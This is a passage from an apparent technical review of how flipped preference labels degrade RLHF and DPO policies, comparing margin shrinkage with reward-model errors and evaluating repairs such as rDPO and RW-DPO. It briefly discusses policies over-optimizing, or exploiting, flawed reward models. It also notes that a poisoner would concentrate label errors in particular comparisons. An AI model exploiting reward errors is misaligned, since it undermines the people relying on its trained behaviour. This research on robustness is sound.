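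If fine distinctions mattered most, the first variant should have won more often. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to weak, noisy preferences. If so, its agreement with the labels on close pairs may be weak evidence that it judges those pairs well, particularly since its accuracy rose slightly when the labels about preference strength were random. Blurred distinctions may still hurt a policy, but this result makes them a less convincing explanation than smaller margins.

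### Normalized rewards

PPO implementations often normalize rewards, which undoes uniform shrinkage. If flips only multiplied every reward by 0.4, a policy trained on normalized rewards would be as good as one trained with clean labels. This is a serious objection to explaining PPO's loss in win rate by shrinkage.

Normalization removes only part of the effect, because large margins shrink more than small ones. At 30% flips, a margin of 0.5 keeps 39% of its size and a margin of 3 keeps only 25%. If normalization restores the first to 0.5, the second becomes about 1.9. Training then penalizes very bad responses less than it would with clean labels.

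Shrinkage can also vary from prompt to prompt. Razin and colleagues normalized rewards using a single mean and standard deviation for all prompts, so prompts with tiny reward differences still contributed almost nothing to training. Learning was also slow with a second normalization method. Label noise could cause a milder version of this problem when a dataset combines sources with different amounts of natural noise. Some methods divide by the standard deviation within each prompt, which would also remove the differences in shrinkage between prompts.

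Normalization creates a different problem because it enlarges the reward model's errors along with its useful signal. Suppose that with clean labels, the true part of the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the true part to 0.4 and leaves the errors at 0.3, the total standard deviation is 0.5. Restoring it to about 1 doubles both parts, to 0.8 and 0.6. The reward then pushes the policy about as strongly as before, but errors account for more of the push. If rewards are normally distributed, accuracy in this example falls from 91% to 80%, so an accuracy test would now detect the damage.

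For PPO with normalized rewards, smaller margins are therefore unlikely to cause a large fall in win rate while accuracy barely changes. Wu found that swapped labels also reduced the gains from best-of-N, but smaller margins can't explain any of that loss because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. Shrinkage should matter most in DPO, which fixes β in advance and never rescales the implicit reward. A developer who knew the flip rate could offset uniform shrinkage by lowering β, but this would enlarge the errors, as normalization does.

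## Do noisy labels push the policy too far or hold it back?

If flipped labels cause harm through reward errors that grow during training, the policy should move too far from the reference policy, and its gold reward should rise and then fall. If they cause harm by shrinking margins, the policy should move too little and gain less gold reward. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by tracking KL divergence and gold reward together.

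### What each mechanism predicts

Suppose again that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that flips multiply every learned reward by c. The optimal policy then raises the average true reward by c · s²/β, at a distance of

KL = c² · s² / (2β²).

With c = 1 − 2ε, flipping 10% of the labels reduces the KL divergence to 64% of its clean level, flipping 30% reduces it to 16%, and flipping 40% to 4%. Combining the two formulas gives

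gain = s · √(2 · KL),

which no longer contains c. If flips only shrink margins, clean and noisy policies therefore lie on the same curve of gold reward against KL, and the noisy policy just stops earlier on it.

When the reward model ranks responses incorrectly, the policy gains less true reward at any given KL. If the learned reward has a correlation of ρ with the true reward, the gain is ρ times what optimizing the true reward would give. If the errors also grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, the true reward eventually falls as KL increases.

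| Effect of flips | KL at the same β | Gold reward at the same KL | Effect of lowering β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller margins only | Lower | Unchanged | Restores the clean result |
| Errors in the ordering | Depends on the spread of the rewards | Lower | Helps partly at best |
| Errors that grow with distance | Can be higher | Lower, and eventually falling | Can make the policy worse |

### PPO policies that went too far

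The clearest case of a policy going too far is the PPO simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which flipping 30% of the preference labels greatly reduced the win rate. They trained one policy against a clean reward model and another against a noisy one, and scored both during training with a public 6.9-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant. The first policy's score kept improving. The score of the policy trained against the noisy reward model declined late in training, and that policy also had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy.

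Smaller margins don't explain why the noisy policy moved further than the clean one, because they would have produced less movement. The researchers used PPO-max, a version of PPO that normalizes rewards, so the smaller margins had little chance to restrain the policy, but normalization doesn't explain the extra movement either. The noisy reward model may have relied more on something easy to increase, such as length. Longer responses also have a higher total KL, because KL adds up over tokens, so the policy may not have changed as much per token as the total suggests. Another possibility is that PPO's value model, which predicts future rewards, started from the same noisy reward model and made the updates less reliable.

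The simulation also compares the policies at the same point in training, not at the same KL. The clean policy might have declined too if it had moved as far as the noisy one.

Coste and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty prevents over-optimization. For single reward models trained with 25% of labels flipped, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced gold reward. A penalty of only 0.01 gave the best final gold reward, the same as with clean labels, even though the policy still over-optimized. When they optimized the average of five reward models, however, the flips raised the best penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. Noise can therefore push a PPO policy too far, but a stronger KL penalty doesn't recover the gold reward lost to the flips.

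### DPO policies that fell short

Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with DPO. They trained GPT-2-large to control the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the gold reward and β = 0.1. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, both KL and gold reward rose more slowly over one pass through the data than with clean labels. They attribute the weaker performance to this slower convergence.

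The experiment by Luo and colleagues can be used to test whether noise slows training, although it doesn't include KL measurements. With clean labels, training for one pass instead of two lowered the win rate by 12.2 points, nearly as much as the 15.5-point drop from flipping 30% of the labels and training for two passes.

The effects of flips and of shorter training can be put on a common scale. Early in DPO training, flipped labels cancel some of the correct ones, which leaves 1 − 2ε of the push from clean labels. Two passes with 30% flips should then be worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 clean passes. One pass with 10% flips should also be worth 0.8. The table orders all eight DPO results by this number:

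| Equivalent clean passes | Actual training | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One pass, 30% flips | 26.4% | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | One pass, 20% flips | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| 0.8 | One pass, 10% flips | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| 0.8 | Two passes, 30% flips | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| 1.0 | One pass, no flips | 37.8% | 64.7% |
| 1.2 | Two passes, 20% flips | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 1.6 | Two passes, 10% flips | 45.9% | 65.5% |
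| 2.0 | Two passes, no flips | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The two policies with 0.8 equivalent passes have nearly the same win rate and accuracy, although one had three times the flip rate of the other. Win rate rises steadily down the table. The strange accuracy results also fit this ordering, since accuracy dips around one equivalent pass and then recovers. Flips may have raised accuracy in the one-pass runs just by keeping the policies at a stage before the dip.

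The very low β of 0.01 in this experiment helps explain why the rule works so well. Even when the policy has changed the log-odds between two responses by 20, the implicit margin is only 0.2 and the comparison keeps 90% of its initial weight, so flipped and correct labels can keep cancelling throughout training. The rule also explains why a second pass helps less at 30% flips. That pass adds only 0.4 equivalent passes, so its smaller benefit doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of noise compounds.

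Slower training is thus the best explanation for the amplification Luo and colleagues found. The evidence is still limited to eight averages, only two of which have the same predicted value, and the rule ignores changes in the learning rate during training. A direct test would be to train for five passes with 30% of labels flipped. If slower training is the whole problem, the result should match two clean passes. New comparisons would be better than repeated ones, because a policy can memorize flipped labels it sees many times.

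### Stronger restraint in DPO

Gao and colleagues found that raising β generally didn't reduce the harm from noise, though it should if flipped labels push DPO policies too far. On TL;DR, a higher β sometimes lowered the win rate further, both with random flips and with one of the kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs. They also increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so makes individual labels harder to memorize. The added dropout significantly lowered win rates.

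We would expect both results if the policies hadn't moved far enough. But the starting value of β was 0.5, fifty times the value Luo and colleagues used, so there may have been little excess movement to prevent. Gao and colleagues also tried only stronger restraint. The best test of whether noise holds policies back would be to weaken the restraint.

When discussing this result, the paper also cites a known limitation of the KL penalty in DPO. Most comparisons have only one label. Whatever the penalty strength β, the policy can keep lowering its loss on such a comparison by widening the margin in the labelled direction. A higher β makes the loss flatten out sooner, but it doesn't set a firm limit on how far the policy can move. A stronger penalty could therefore fail to help even if the policy had gone too far.

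Gao and colleagues expect their findings to apply to PPO because it optimizes essentially the same objective, though they haven't tested this. But in PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues, a strong enough KL penalty eliminated over-optimization, which suggests that the penalty behaves differently in PPO.

### Signs that slower movement is not the whole problem

Wu and colleagues tried lower values of β on IMDB with 40% of labels flipped, and none restored clean performance. If flips only shrank margins, dividing β by five should have restored it. In the same paper, lowering β did help with a different kind of noise, low-quality text in the data for the reference policy. When all of that data was low quality, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1.

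This counts against pure shrinkage, though less strongly than it may seem. The DPO gradient for one comparison has the size

β · σ(−β · Δ),

multiplied by the gradient of Δ, where Δ is how much the policy has changed the log-odds between the two responses. At the start Δ is zero, so the size is β/2 and a lower β makes the first steps smaller. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the steps and remove most of this difference, but they don't turn a lower β into faster progress. Lowering β mainly lets the policy travel further before the loss flattens out. If the runs with lower β also lasted only one pass, they may have ended too early to benefit.

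The KL measurements on Anthropic's HH dialogues are harder to reconcile with pure shrinkage. With 40% of labels flipped, the DPO policy had a KL divergence of 8.32 from the reference. In the normal-distribution example, a policy whose divergence all went toward improving its responses would raise their average quality by about four standard deviations and almost always beat the reference. The DPO policy won only 49.0% of the time against the dataset's preferred responses.

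Some of this waste is normal for DPO, since the policy trained on unflipped labels won only 54.4%. But Wu and colleagues also trained a policy with a noise-robust variant of DPO, using the same flipped labels and the same β. That policy moved slightly less, with a KL of 7.96, and won 61.7%. The plain DPO policy had therefore moved far enough to do much better, but in a less useful direction.

### Best-of-N with the distance held fixed

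In best-of-N sampling, the distance the policy moves does not depend on how well the reward model ranks responses. The KL divergence is approximately ln N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of samples, so for N = 64 it is about 3.2 however noisy the reward model is.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts with Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open-weight model. Reward models trained with different shares of swapped labels then selected from the first few responses or from all 64, and a clean reward model gave the selected responses a gold score. When the clean reward model made the selection itself, the gold score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero.

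Noise can't have held these policies back, because at each N they were all the same distance from the reference. The noisy reward models just ranked the responses less well. Compounding would have made the gold scores fall at large N, but they didn't.

Scores rose with N under every noisy reward model, as they would under any reward model. The highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32, even if all of them are random. Wu compares the rise to over-optimization, but it doesn't show which mechanism is at work.

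The choice of gold model is a more serious weakness. The gold model is the clean version of the reward models under test, so it shares any errors that come from the original data, such as a bias toward longer responses, and can't penalize selection that exploits them. The clean reward model also has an advantage because a copy of it scores the responses it selects, and this may exaggerate the loss caused by noise.

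Wu's curves also cover a short KL range, so they may end before any decline would begin. Coste and colleagues, who did see over-optimization with flipped labels, went up to a KL of about 8.4.

### Algorithm, training length or flip rate?

The flip rate alone doesn't determine whether a policy goes too far or falls short. Flipping 30% of the labels slowed the growth of KL in DPO training on IMDB but increased KL in the PPO simulation by Zhang and colleagues. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the algorithm was the cause.

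The effect probably depends on the algorithm, because PPO often normalizes rewards and trains on new responses, while DPO does neither. But El Mansouri and colleagues proved that noise can also hold back reinforcement learning, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw DPO policies go too far even without flipped labels.

The explanation that best fits the results is that noisy labels hold the policy back early in training and push it too far later. Early on, correct labels outnumber flipped ones, and noise mostly slows the policy's progress. Once the policy has made the easier improvements, more of its remaining gains in learned reward come from errors in that reward. The noisy PPO policy's gold score fell only late in training, while the DPO policies of Luo and colleagues were still improving in their second pass through the data. In best-of-N sampling, the decline appeared in the experiment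 with thousands of samples but not in the one with 64.

If this is right, the flip rate affects how soon the harm from errors overtakes the remaining gains, and the same noisy dataset could hold the policy back in a short run but push it too far in a long one. None of these experiments trained a DPO policy on flipped labels long enough to observe this change, so the change remains an inference from separate studies.

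### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would measure gold reward against KL at several flip rates, in both PPO and DPO. Coste and colleagues came closest by plotting these curves for best-of-N and PPO, with no flips and with 25% flips, but they didn't test DPO.

The experimenters would start every run from the same reference policy and use a gold reward model to label the comparisons. They could then flip 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels, train with several values of β, and save the policy at regular intervals. Let G₀(K) be the gold reward of the clean-label policy at KL divergence K, and G_ε(K) that of the policy trained with flip rate ε. If the two policies finish at distances K₀ and K_ε, the loss in gold reward splits exactly into two parts:

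G₀(K₀) − G_ε(K_ε) = [G₀(K₀) − G₀(K_ε)] + [G₀(K_ε) − G_ε(K_ε)].

The first bracket is the loss from moving a different distance, and the second is the loss at the same distance. Suppose the clean policy has a gold reward of 1.4 at a KL of 4 and finishes with 2.0 at a KL of 10, while the noisy policy finishes with 1.0 at a KL of 4. Then 0.6 of the loss comes from moving less and 0.4 from moving in a worse direction. If the noisy policy moves further than the clean one, the clean run has to continue until it reaches the same distance.

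The PPO runs should include versions with and without normalized rewards, to separate the effect of normalization from the algorithm's. The DPO runs should continue well past two passes, preferably with new comparisons. It would also help to record response length and to score the final policies with a second gold model trained on different data.

All runs also need to estimate KL divergence the same way. For PPO, Coste and colleagues averaged half the squared log-ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities, which is accurate only when the two are close. If the log-ratio were 10 for every response, the KL divergence would be 10, but this estimate would be 50.

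## Does it matter which comparisons are flipped?

Most of the experiments so far flipped labels at random. The competing explanations predict different results for flips that target particular comparisons. If noise lowers win rate by blurring fine distinctions, flips should do the most harm on pairs of similar quality. If noise lowers it by creating large reward errors that the policy exploits, flips should do more harm on pairs where one response is much better, because they reward plainly bad responses.

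Two experiments tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that policies did about equally badly whichever pattern the label errors followed. Wu found that flipping close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping pairs in which one response was clearly better left it largely intact.

### Errors that are likelier on close pairs

Let Δ be the difference in gold reward between the better and the worse response. Gao and colleagues simulated three kinds of noise:

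- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise gives the better response the label with probability σ(Δ/γ), so errors are likelier on close pairs. A larger γ means more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each response's gold reward and labels whichever response then scores higher.

They tuned the last two to produce the same overall noise rates as the first. Their settings for TL;DR imply these error rates at different margins:

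| Gold margin Δ | Random, 20% noise | Stochastic, 20% noise | Random, 40% noise | Stochastic, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% | 40% | 32% |

Gaussian noise gives nearly the same error rates as stochastic noise, within about one percentage point at each of these margins. This assumes the published setting is the error in the difference between two rewards, the interpretation that fits the published noise rates. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of two error patterns than of three.

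The similar win rates are also weaker evidence than they seem. At 40% noise, where win rate falls steeply, the stochastic errors are spread almost as evenly as the random ones. At 20% noise, the two kinds of error are spread very differently, but win rate has fallen so little that any difference in their effects would be hard to detect.

Under all three kinds of noise, most labels on any pair are still right. Labels with stochastic noise follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with every reward divided by γ.

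### Reversing every close pair

Wu's targeted test used the same HH-RLHF comparisons as the uniform swaps described earlier. In one version, Wu reversed the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward margins, and in the other the 30% with the largest. The table shows how many test pairs the smaller reward model, DeBERTa, then ordered differently from a model trained on the original labels:

| Reversed training pairs | Test pairs ordered differently |
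|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30% with the largest margins | 23% |
| 30% with the smallest margins | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Reversing the close pairs did notably more damage than reversing pairs at random, while reversing the lopsided ones did only a little more. The damage probably also spread beyond close pairs. If the model had learned to reverse close pairs and nothing else, and the test set contained the same share of them as the training set, only about 30% of test pairs would have changed.

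The biggest difference from Gao and colleagues' work is that Wu reversed every selected label. If gold margins are normally distributed, 30% stochastic noise on TL;DR would make about 44% of the labels wrong on the closest 30% of pairs. A model that averages over many such labels still learns the right order, but reversing every label on close pairs consistently teaches it the wrong order, and more data makes it more confident in that order.

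The two studies also measured different things. Gao and colleagues report win rates but not accuracy. Wu tested the targeted swaps only on reward models and used only uniform swaps in the best-of-N runs. A mistake on a close pair lowers quality only slightly, so a policy might get worse by less than one would expect from the 40% figure.

The two studies may also define "close" differently. Gao and colleagues took margins from the same gold reward that defined the correct labels. Wu doesn't say, when describing the swaps, which model supplied the margins. If it was a reward model trained on the same data, the close pairs are those that this model scored almost equally, and a person may find some of them easy to judge.

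Wu presumably ranked pairs by the size of the margin and ignored its sign. Otherwise the lowest 30% would consist largely of pairs on which the model disagreed with the human label, and reversing those labels can help. *RLTHF* (2025), on directing human labelling to the hardest comparisons, reports a test that reversed the labels a reward model contradicted (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). DPO did better on balance with the changed labels.

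*PLC-DPO* includes an intermediate case, in which close pairs get arbitrary labels instead of reversed ones. The experimenters replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback comparisons with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and marked one response as preferred anyway. The lead of their noise-robust method over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. On two other datasets, flipping 30% of labels raised that lead from about zero to 22.3 and 19.5 points. Arbitrary labels on ties thus seem to hurt DPO, but only about half as much as the same number of flips. That is roughly what one would expect, because an arbitrary label is like a label flipped half the time. (The lead is an indirect measure, since it also depends on how well the robust method copes.)

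### Training on different parts of a dataset

Zhang and colleagues compared kinds of comparisons without flipping any labels. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs, recorded the loss on each comparison, and formed three subsets, each containing half of the data:

- Robust comparisons had the lowest average loss.
- Non-robust comparisons had the highest average loss. Some of their labels look plainly wrong, such as one that favours advice on stealing a neighbour's jewellery over a response that declines to give any.
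- Ambiguous comparisons had the loss that varied most between epochs. Many were pairs that people find hard to tell apart.

They then trained a reward model on each subset and used it to train a policy. These are the policies' win rates, with ties counted as half, probably against the target responses from supervised fine-tuning:

| Training data for the reward model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
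| Robust half | 59.6% | 73.3% |
| All comparisons | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Non-robust half | 45.2% | 57.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 39.0% | 52.7% |

Adding the non-robust half of the dataset to the robust half doubled the amount of data but lowered the win rate by 6 points on helpfulness and 13.5 points on harmlessness.

The ambiguous half produced the worst policies, which is consistent with label noise doing the most damage on close pairs. But a reward model learns little from a dataset of close pairs even when every label is right. The ambiguous half also overlaps the other two subsets, and high loss can mean either a wrong label or a hard comparison. The results show that including some comparisons makes the policy worse, but they don't separate the effect of flips on close pairs from that of flips on lopsided ones.

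### Flips that follow a rule

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu and colleagues chose which comparisons to flip using a small logistic model, which computed a flip probability from features such as the responses' length, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model) and the reward margin. They flipped a label whenever this probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the model so that the desired share of comparisons crossed that threshold. Comparisons with similar features therefore tended to be flipped or left alone together.

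They trained Pythia-1B with DPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each policy with the model from which training started:

| Flip rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | Golden HH accuracy | Golden HH win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
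| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy falls about as far as it would if the policies had learned the flipping rule. A model with accuracy a that reversed its answers on a share ε of test pairs would score a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε. At 40% flips, this predicts 53.6% on UltraFeedback and 59.8% on Golden HH, close to the measured 51.9% and 58.6%. But DPO's accuracy fell to a similar level, 53.2%, when Kong and colleagues flipped 40% of Golden HH labels at random, so the match doesn't prove the policies learned the rule. The dataset may account for much of the decline.

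Flipping 10% of the labels in Golden HH lowered win rate more than any other experiment discussed here at that flip rate. Win rate fell by 53 points and accuracy by 5.4, a ratio of about 10. In log-odds, the losses are 2.6 and 1.8, so the ratio is only 1.4. Accuracy started so close to 100% that a loss of 5.4 points means about six times as many errors.

At 34.1%, the policy was also clearly worse than its starting model, which smaller margins alone can't explain. Xu and colleagues think DPO is especially fragile when the preferred and rejected responses come from very different sources, as they do in Golden HH.

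On UltraFeedback, win rate recovered at 30% and 40% flips while accuracy approached chance. At 40%, accuracy was 16.4 points below its unflipped level and win rate was only 2.6 points below, which is the opposite of amplification. The unflipped run isn't quite comparable, because it kept comparisons whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, and the runs with flips left them out. The flipping rule may also have differed between flip rates, since the researchers initialized it at random. With larger models on UltraFeedback, going from 20% to 40% flips lowered accuracy and win rate by similar amounts. Accuracy fell 8.9 points and win rate 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell 9.3 points and win rate 10.4 for Mistral-7B.

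The main experiments in that paper have no random flips for comparison, but Luo and colleagues ran simulations comparing random flips with flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, which was a linear function of several other features. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle between DPO's learned preference and the true one was 0.59 with the tied flips and 0.38 with random ones. When they flipped only lopsided comparisons, with true margins of at least 3.5, flip rates of 5% and 10% roughly doubled the angle, from 0.078 with correct labels to 0.150. Flips on lopsided pairs can therefore also distort the learned preference substantially, at least in a simple model.

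Structured errors do harm when they repeatedly flip the same kind of comparison, but they aren't always worse than random ones. The rating shifts in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, for example, were nearly harmless.

### Labels from weak models and hurried people

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used a small model as the source of labeling errors. They fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's answers, then trained it with several rounds of DPO on comparisons judged by the small model. In one setting, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems. Other settings included database queries and safe instruction-following, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. DPO added little or nothing to supervised fine-tuning and sometimes made the model worse.

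The bad comparisons seem to be the main cause. When the researchers chose the better answer by checking candidates against the correct answer, DPO did improve the model, even though the fine-tuning data still contained the small model's errors.

They also varied the KL penalty, β. With correct comparisons, a lower β gave better results. With the small model's comparisons, a low β made the policy worse than before DPO, and it improved slightly only when β was fairly high. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that a higher β generally didn't help when the noise was simulated. Ye and colleagues describe errors from weak supervisors as systematic, for example because they come from the same failures of reasoning. Such errors could push a policy too far, while random flips mostly limit how far it moves. But the main experiments don't include random flips at the same error rate, so the difference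 could also come from the tasks or the amount of noise.

Labels from hurried people did less harm than labels from weak models. Workers had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers to an everyday instruction, and supplied 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. DPO with a low β improved a 70-billion-parameter model quickly and then levelled off. Ye and colleagues say this resembles their results with reliable comparisons, and suggest that the task was still fairly easy under time pressure. The human study therefore didn't reproduce the DPO failure that they found with weak models' labels.

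### Why a flip on a close pair is hard to detect

Experimenters can't measure which close comparisons people get wrong in real datasets, because the detection limit of Luo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, prevents them from identifying the flipped labels. An unflipped label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), where d is the true margin, and a flipped one does so with probability 1 − σ(|d|). If a label is equally likely to be flipped or unflipped, the best strategy is to call it flipped whenever it favours the worse response. This is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 38% for d = 0.5 but 1.8% for d = 4.

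To find every flip among n comparisons, every margin would have to be at least about ln n. Luo and colleagues used roughly 20,000 comparisons, so every margin would have to be at least about 9.9. At that margin, annotators would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons.

At realistic flip rates, close pairs are even less informative. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and a particular label favours the worse response. The chance that it was flipped is 86% if d = 4 but only 15% if d = 0.5. On the close pair, the best guess is that the label was not flipped, whichever response it favours.

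Luo and colleagues' method shows the same contrast. In simulations where only lopsided pairs had flipped labels, it flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the others. When labels were flipped at random in a real language model's training data, it flagged 30 to 31% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others.

The limit applies to a single label on a single comparison. Several people labelling the same pair can provide much better evidence, as long as they don't share the same bias.

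### From uniform flips to human errors

Human labeling errors are unlikely to be uniform across comparisons. Pan and colleagues expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *RLTHF* describes wrong human labels as intertwined with the hardest comparisons to annotate. If people err because they are unsure about close pairs, their errors resemble the stochastic noise of Gao and colleagues. Experiments with uniform flips are then a reasonable guide to the effect on win rate at the same total noise rate.

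Random label flips are a poor guide to errors that people share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in annotators' state while they work distort labels systematically, and notes that disagreement between annotators often has structure. A preference for longer or more confident answers could also distort labels systematically. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that combining several people's labels may not remove inconsistencies that depend on the conditions of the task.

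Which comparisons are flipped can matter a lot, as two invented datasets with the same 20% noise rate show. In the first, every label has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the second, the chance is 5% for four-fifths of the comparisons and 80% for the rest, perhaps because the worse response in those is longer and labelers favor length. If three people independently label each comparison and the majority decides, the noise rate falls to 10% in the first dataset but only to 18.5% in the second, because the majority is wrong even more often than a single labeler on the comparisons with 80% noise. With unlimited data, a model would learn the right order for every comparison from the first dataset, but the wrong order for a fifth of them from the second.

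The total noise rate therefore isn't enough to predict the harm from human errors. Developers would also need to know whether any recognizable kind of comparison is mislabelled more than half the time. They could check by having experts relabel a sample and counting errors separately by length difference, topic and difficulty. Someone deliberately poisoning a dataset would try to concentrate errors in this way, so testing with uniform flips is a poor way to measure that threat.

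## Which repairs restore the win rate, and what that says about the cause

Methods that try to undo the harm from flipped labels can also help identify its cause. If a method restores only the size of the margins and the win rate recovers, shrinking margins probably caused the loss. This reasoning fails if the method helps just as much when no labels are flipped, because it may then improve the policy for reasons unrelated to noise.

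### Two losses that move margins in opposite directions

*Provably Robust DPO* compares two losses that apply one flip rate ε to the whole dataset. Let m be the implicit margin in the direction of the label, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), a heuristic that practitioners already used, smooths the labels by mixing in some of the opposite label:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m).

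The paper's own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the opposite label instead and rescales the result:

L_rDPO = ((1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

By the earlier formula, flips change the share of labels that favour response A from p to p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Averaged over these labels, the cDPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A a probability of

ε + (1 − 2ε)p′.

cDPO applies the flip formula a second time, so it shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. When 30% of labels are flipped, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.37 under plain DPO and 0.15 under cDPO.

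Under rDPO the bias cancels. If the correct label has loss ℓ(m), flips replace it with the opposite label a share ε of the time, and the average rDPO loss is

((1 − ε)² − ε²) · ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m).

With unlimited data, rDPO therefore restores the margin of 1. But the variance that flips cause in the loss on a comparison is ε(1 − ε)m² for plain DPO and ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)² for rDPO. At 30% flips, the standard deviation is 2.5 times as large for rDPO as for plain DPO. The correction enlarges the useful signal and the random error by the same factor, so it can't recover information that the flips destroyed.

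The theoretical bound for rDPO includes this cost. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and the reference policy covers those features well, the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping the same bound at 30% flips takes 6.25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. The bound assumes a known flip rate, which developers would have to estimate or tune.

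### cDPO and rDPO under 10 to 30% flips

Luo and colleagues compared both losses with plain DPO and two methods that treat each comparison separately, PLC-DPO and their own RW-DPO. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The opponent was again DPO trained for two passes on clean labels, and these are the results after two passes, in percent:

| Method | Win rate: 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Accuracy: 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
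|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | – | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | – | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 |

With 30% of labels flipped, cDPO has the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. It ranks the responses in held-out comparisons about as accurately as DPO trained on clean labels, but loses to that model on 70% of prompts. The two methods with the highest win rates have the lowest accuracies.

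The results for cDPO and rDPO are consistent with label noise lowering win rate by shrinking margins. cDPO shrinks margins further and lowers win rate, while rDPO restores them and raises it. In both cases, accuracy moves slightly in the opposite direction from win rate. rDPO recovers only part of the loss, regaining 3.5 of the 4.1 points lost at 10% flips, 4.9 of 8.3 at 20%, and 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. Lost information could explain the rest, since it grows with the flip rate and rescaling cannot restore it.

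The optimizer offers another explanation. The strength with which each loss pushes a comparison in the labelled direction simplifies to:

- DPO: σ(−m)
- cDPO: σ(−m) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

When training starts, every margin is zero, so at 30% flips the push on every comparison is 0.5 for DPO, 0.2 for cDPO and 1.25 for rDPO. Luo and colleagues follow the training recipe of *PLC-DPO*, which uses AdamW. Like Adam, AdamW cancels a constant factor in the gradients, so the three losses should start out at the same pace. Their one-pass results are consistent with this, with win rates within 1.4 points of each other at every flip rate. At 30% flips, the win rates are 26.4% for DPO, 25.7% for cDPO and 26.8% for rDPO.

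The losses separate only once margins have grown. At a margin of 0.85, cDPO stops pushing altogether and DPO's push has fallen to 60% of its starting value, while rDPO still has 84%. So rDPO may have recovered only part of the win rate because the optimizer removed much of its correction, and longer training might recover more. (rDPO also never stops pushing, so a flexible policy can keep widening the margins on flipped labels too.)

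In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, the repairs restored the scale of the rewards but recovered almost none of the lost precision in ranking. The relative error, which measures the whole distance from the true model, was 0.63 for DPO and 0.41 for rDPO. The angle, which depends only on how the model ranks responses, was 0.38 for both. It would have been 0.15 with correct labels, and no method they tried got it below 0.37.

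### Reweighting and reversing individual comparisons

PLC-DPO treats every label as partly correct, partly flipped and partly a tie. It compares the policy's current margin with a running average of all margins. A margin well above average counts as evidence that the label is correct, one well below as evidence of a flip, and one near the average as evidence of a tie. The loss combines the plain DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO, and the loss stays close to it for comparisons where the evidence is unclear.

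RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the observed label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

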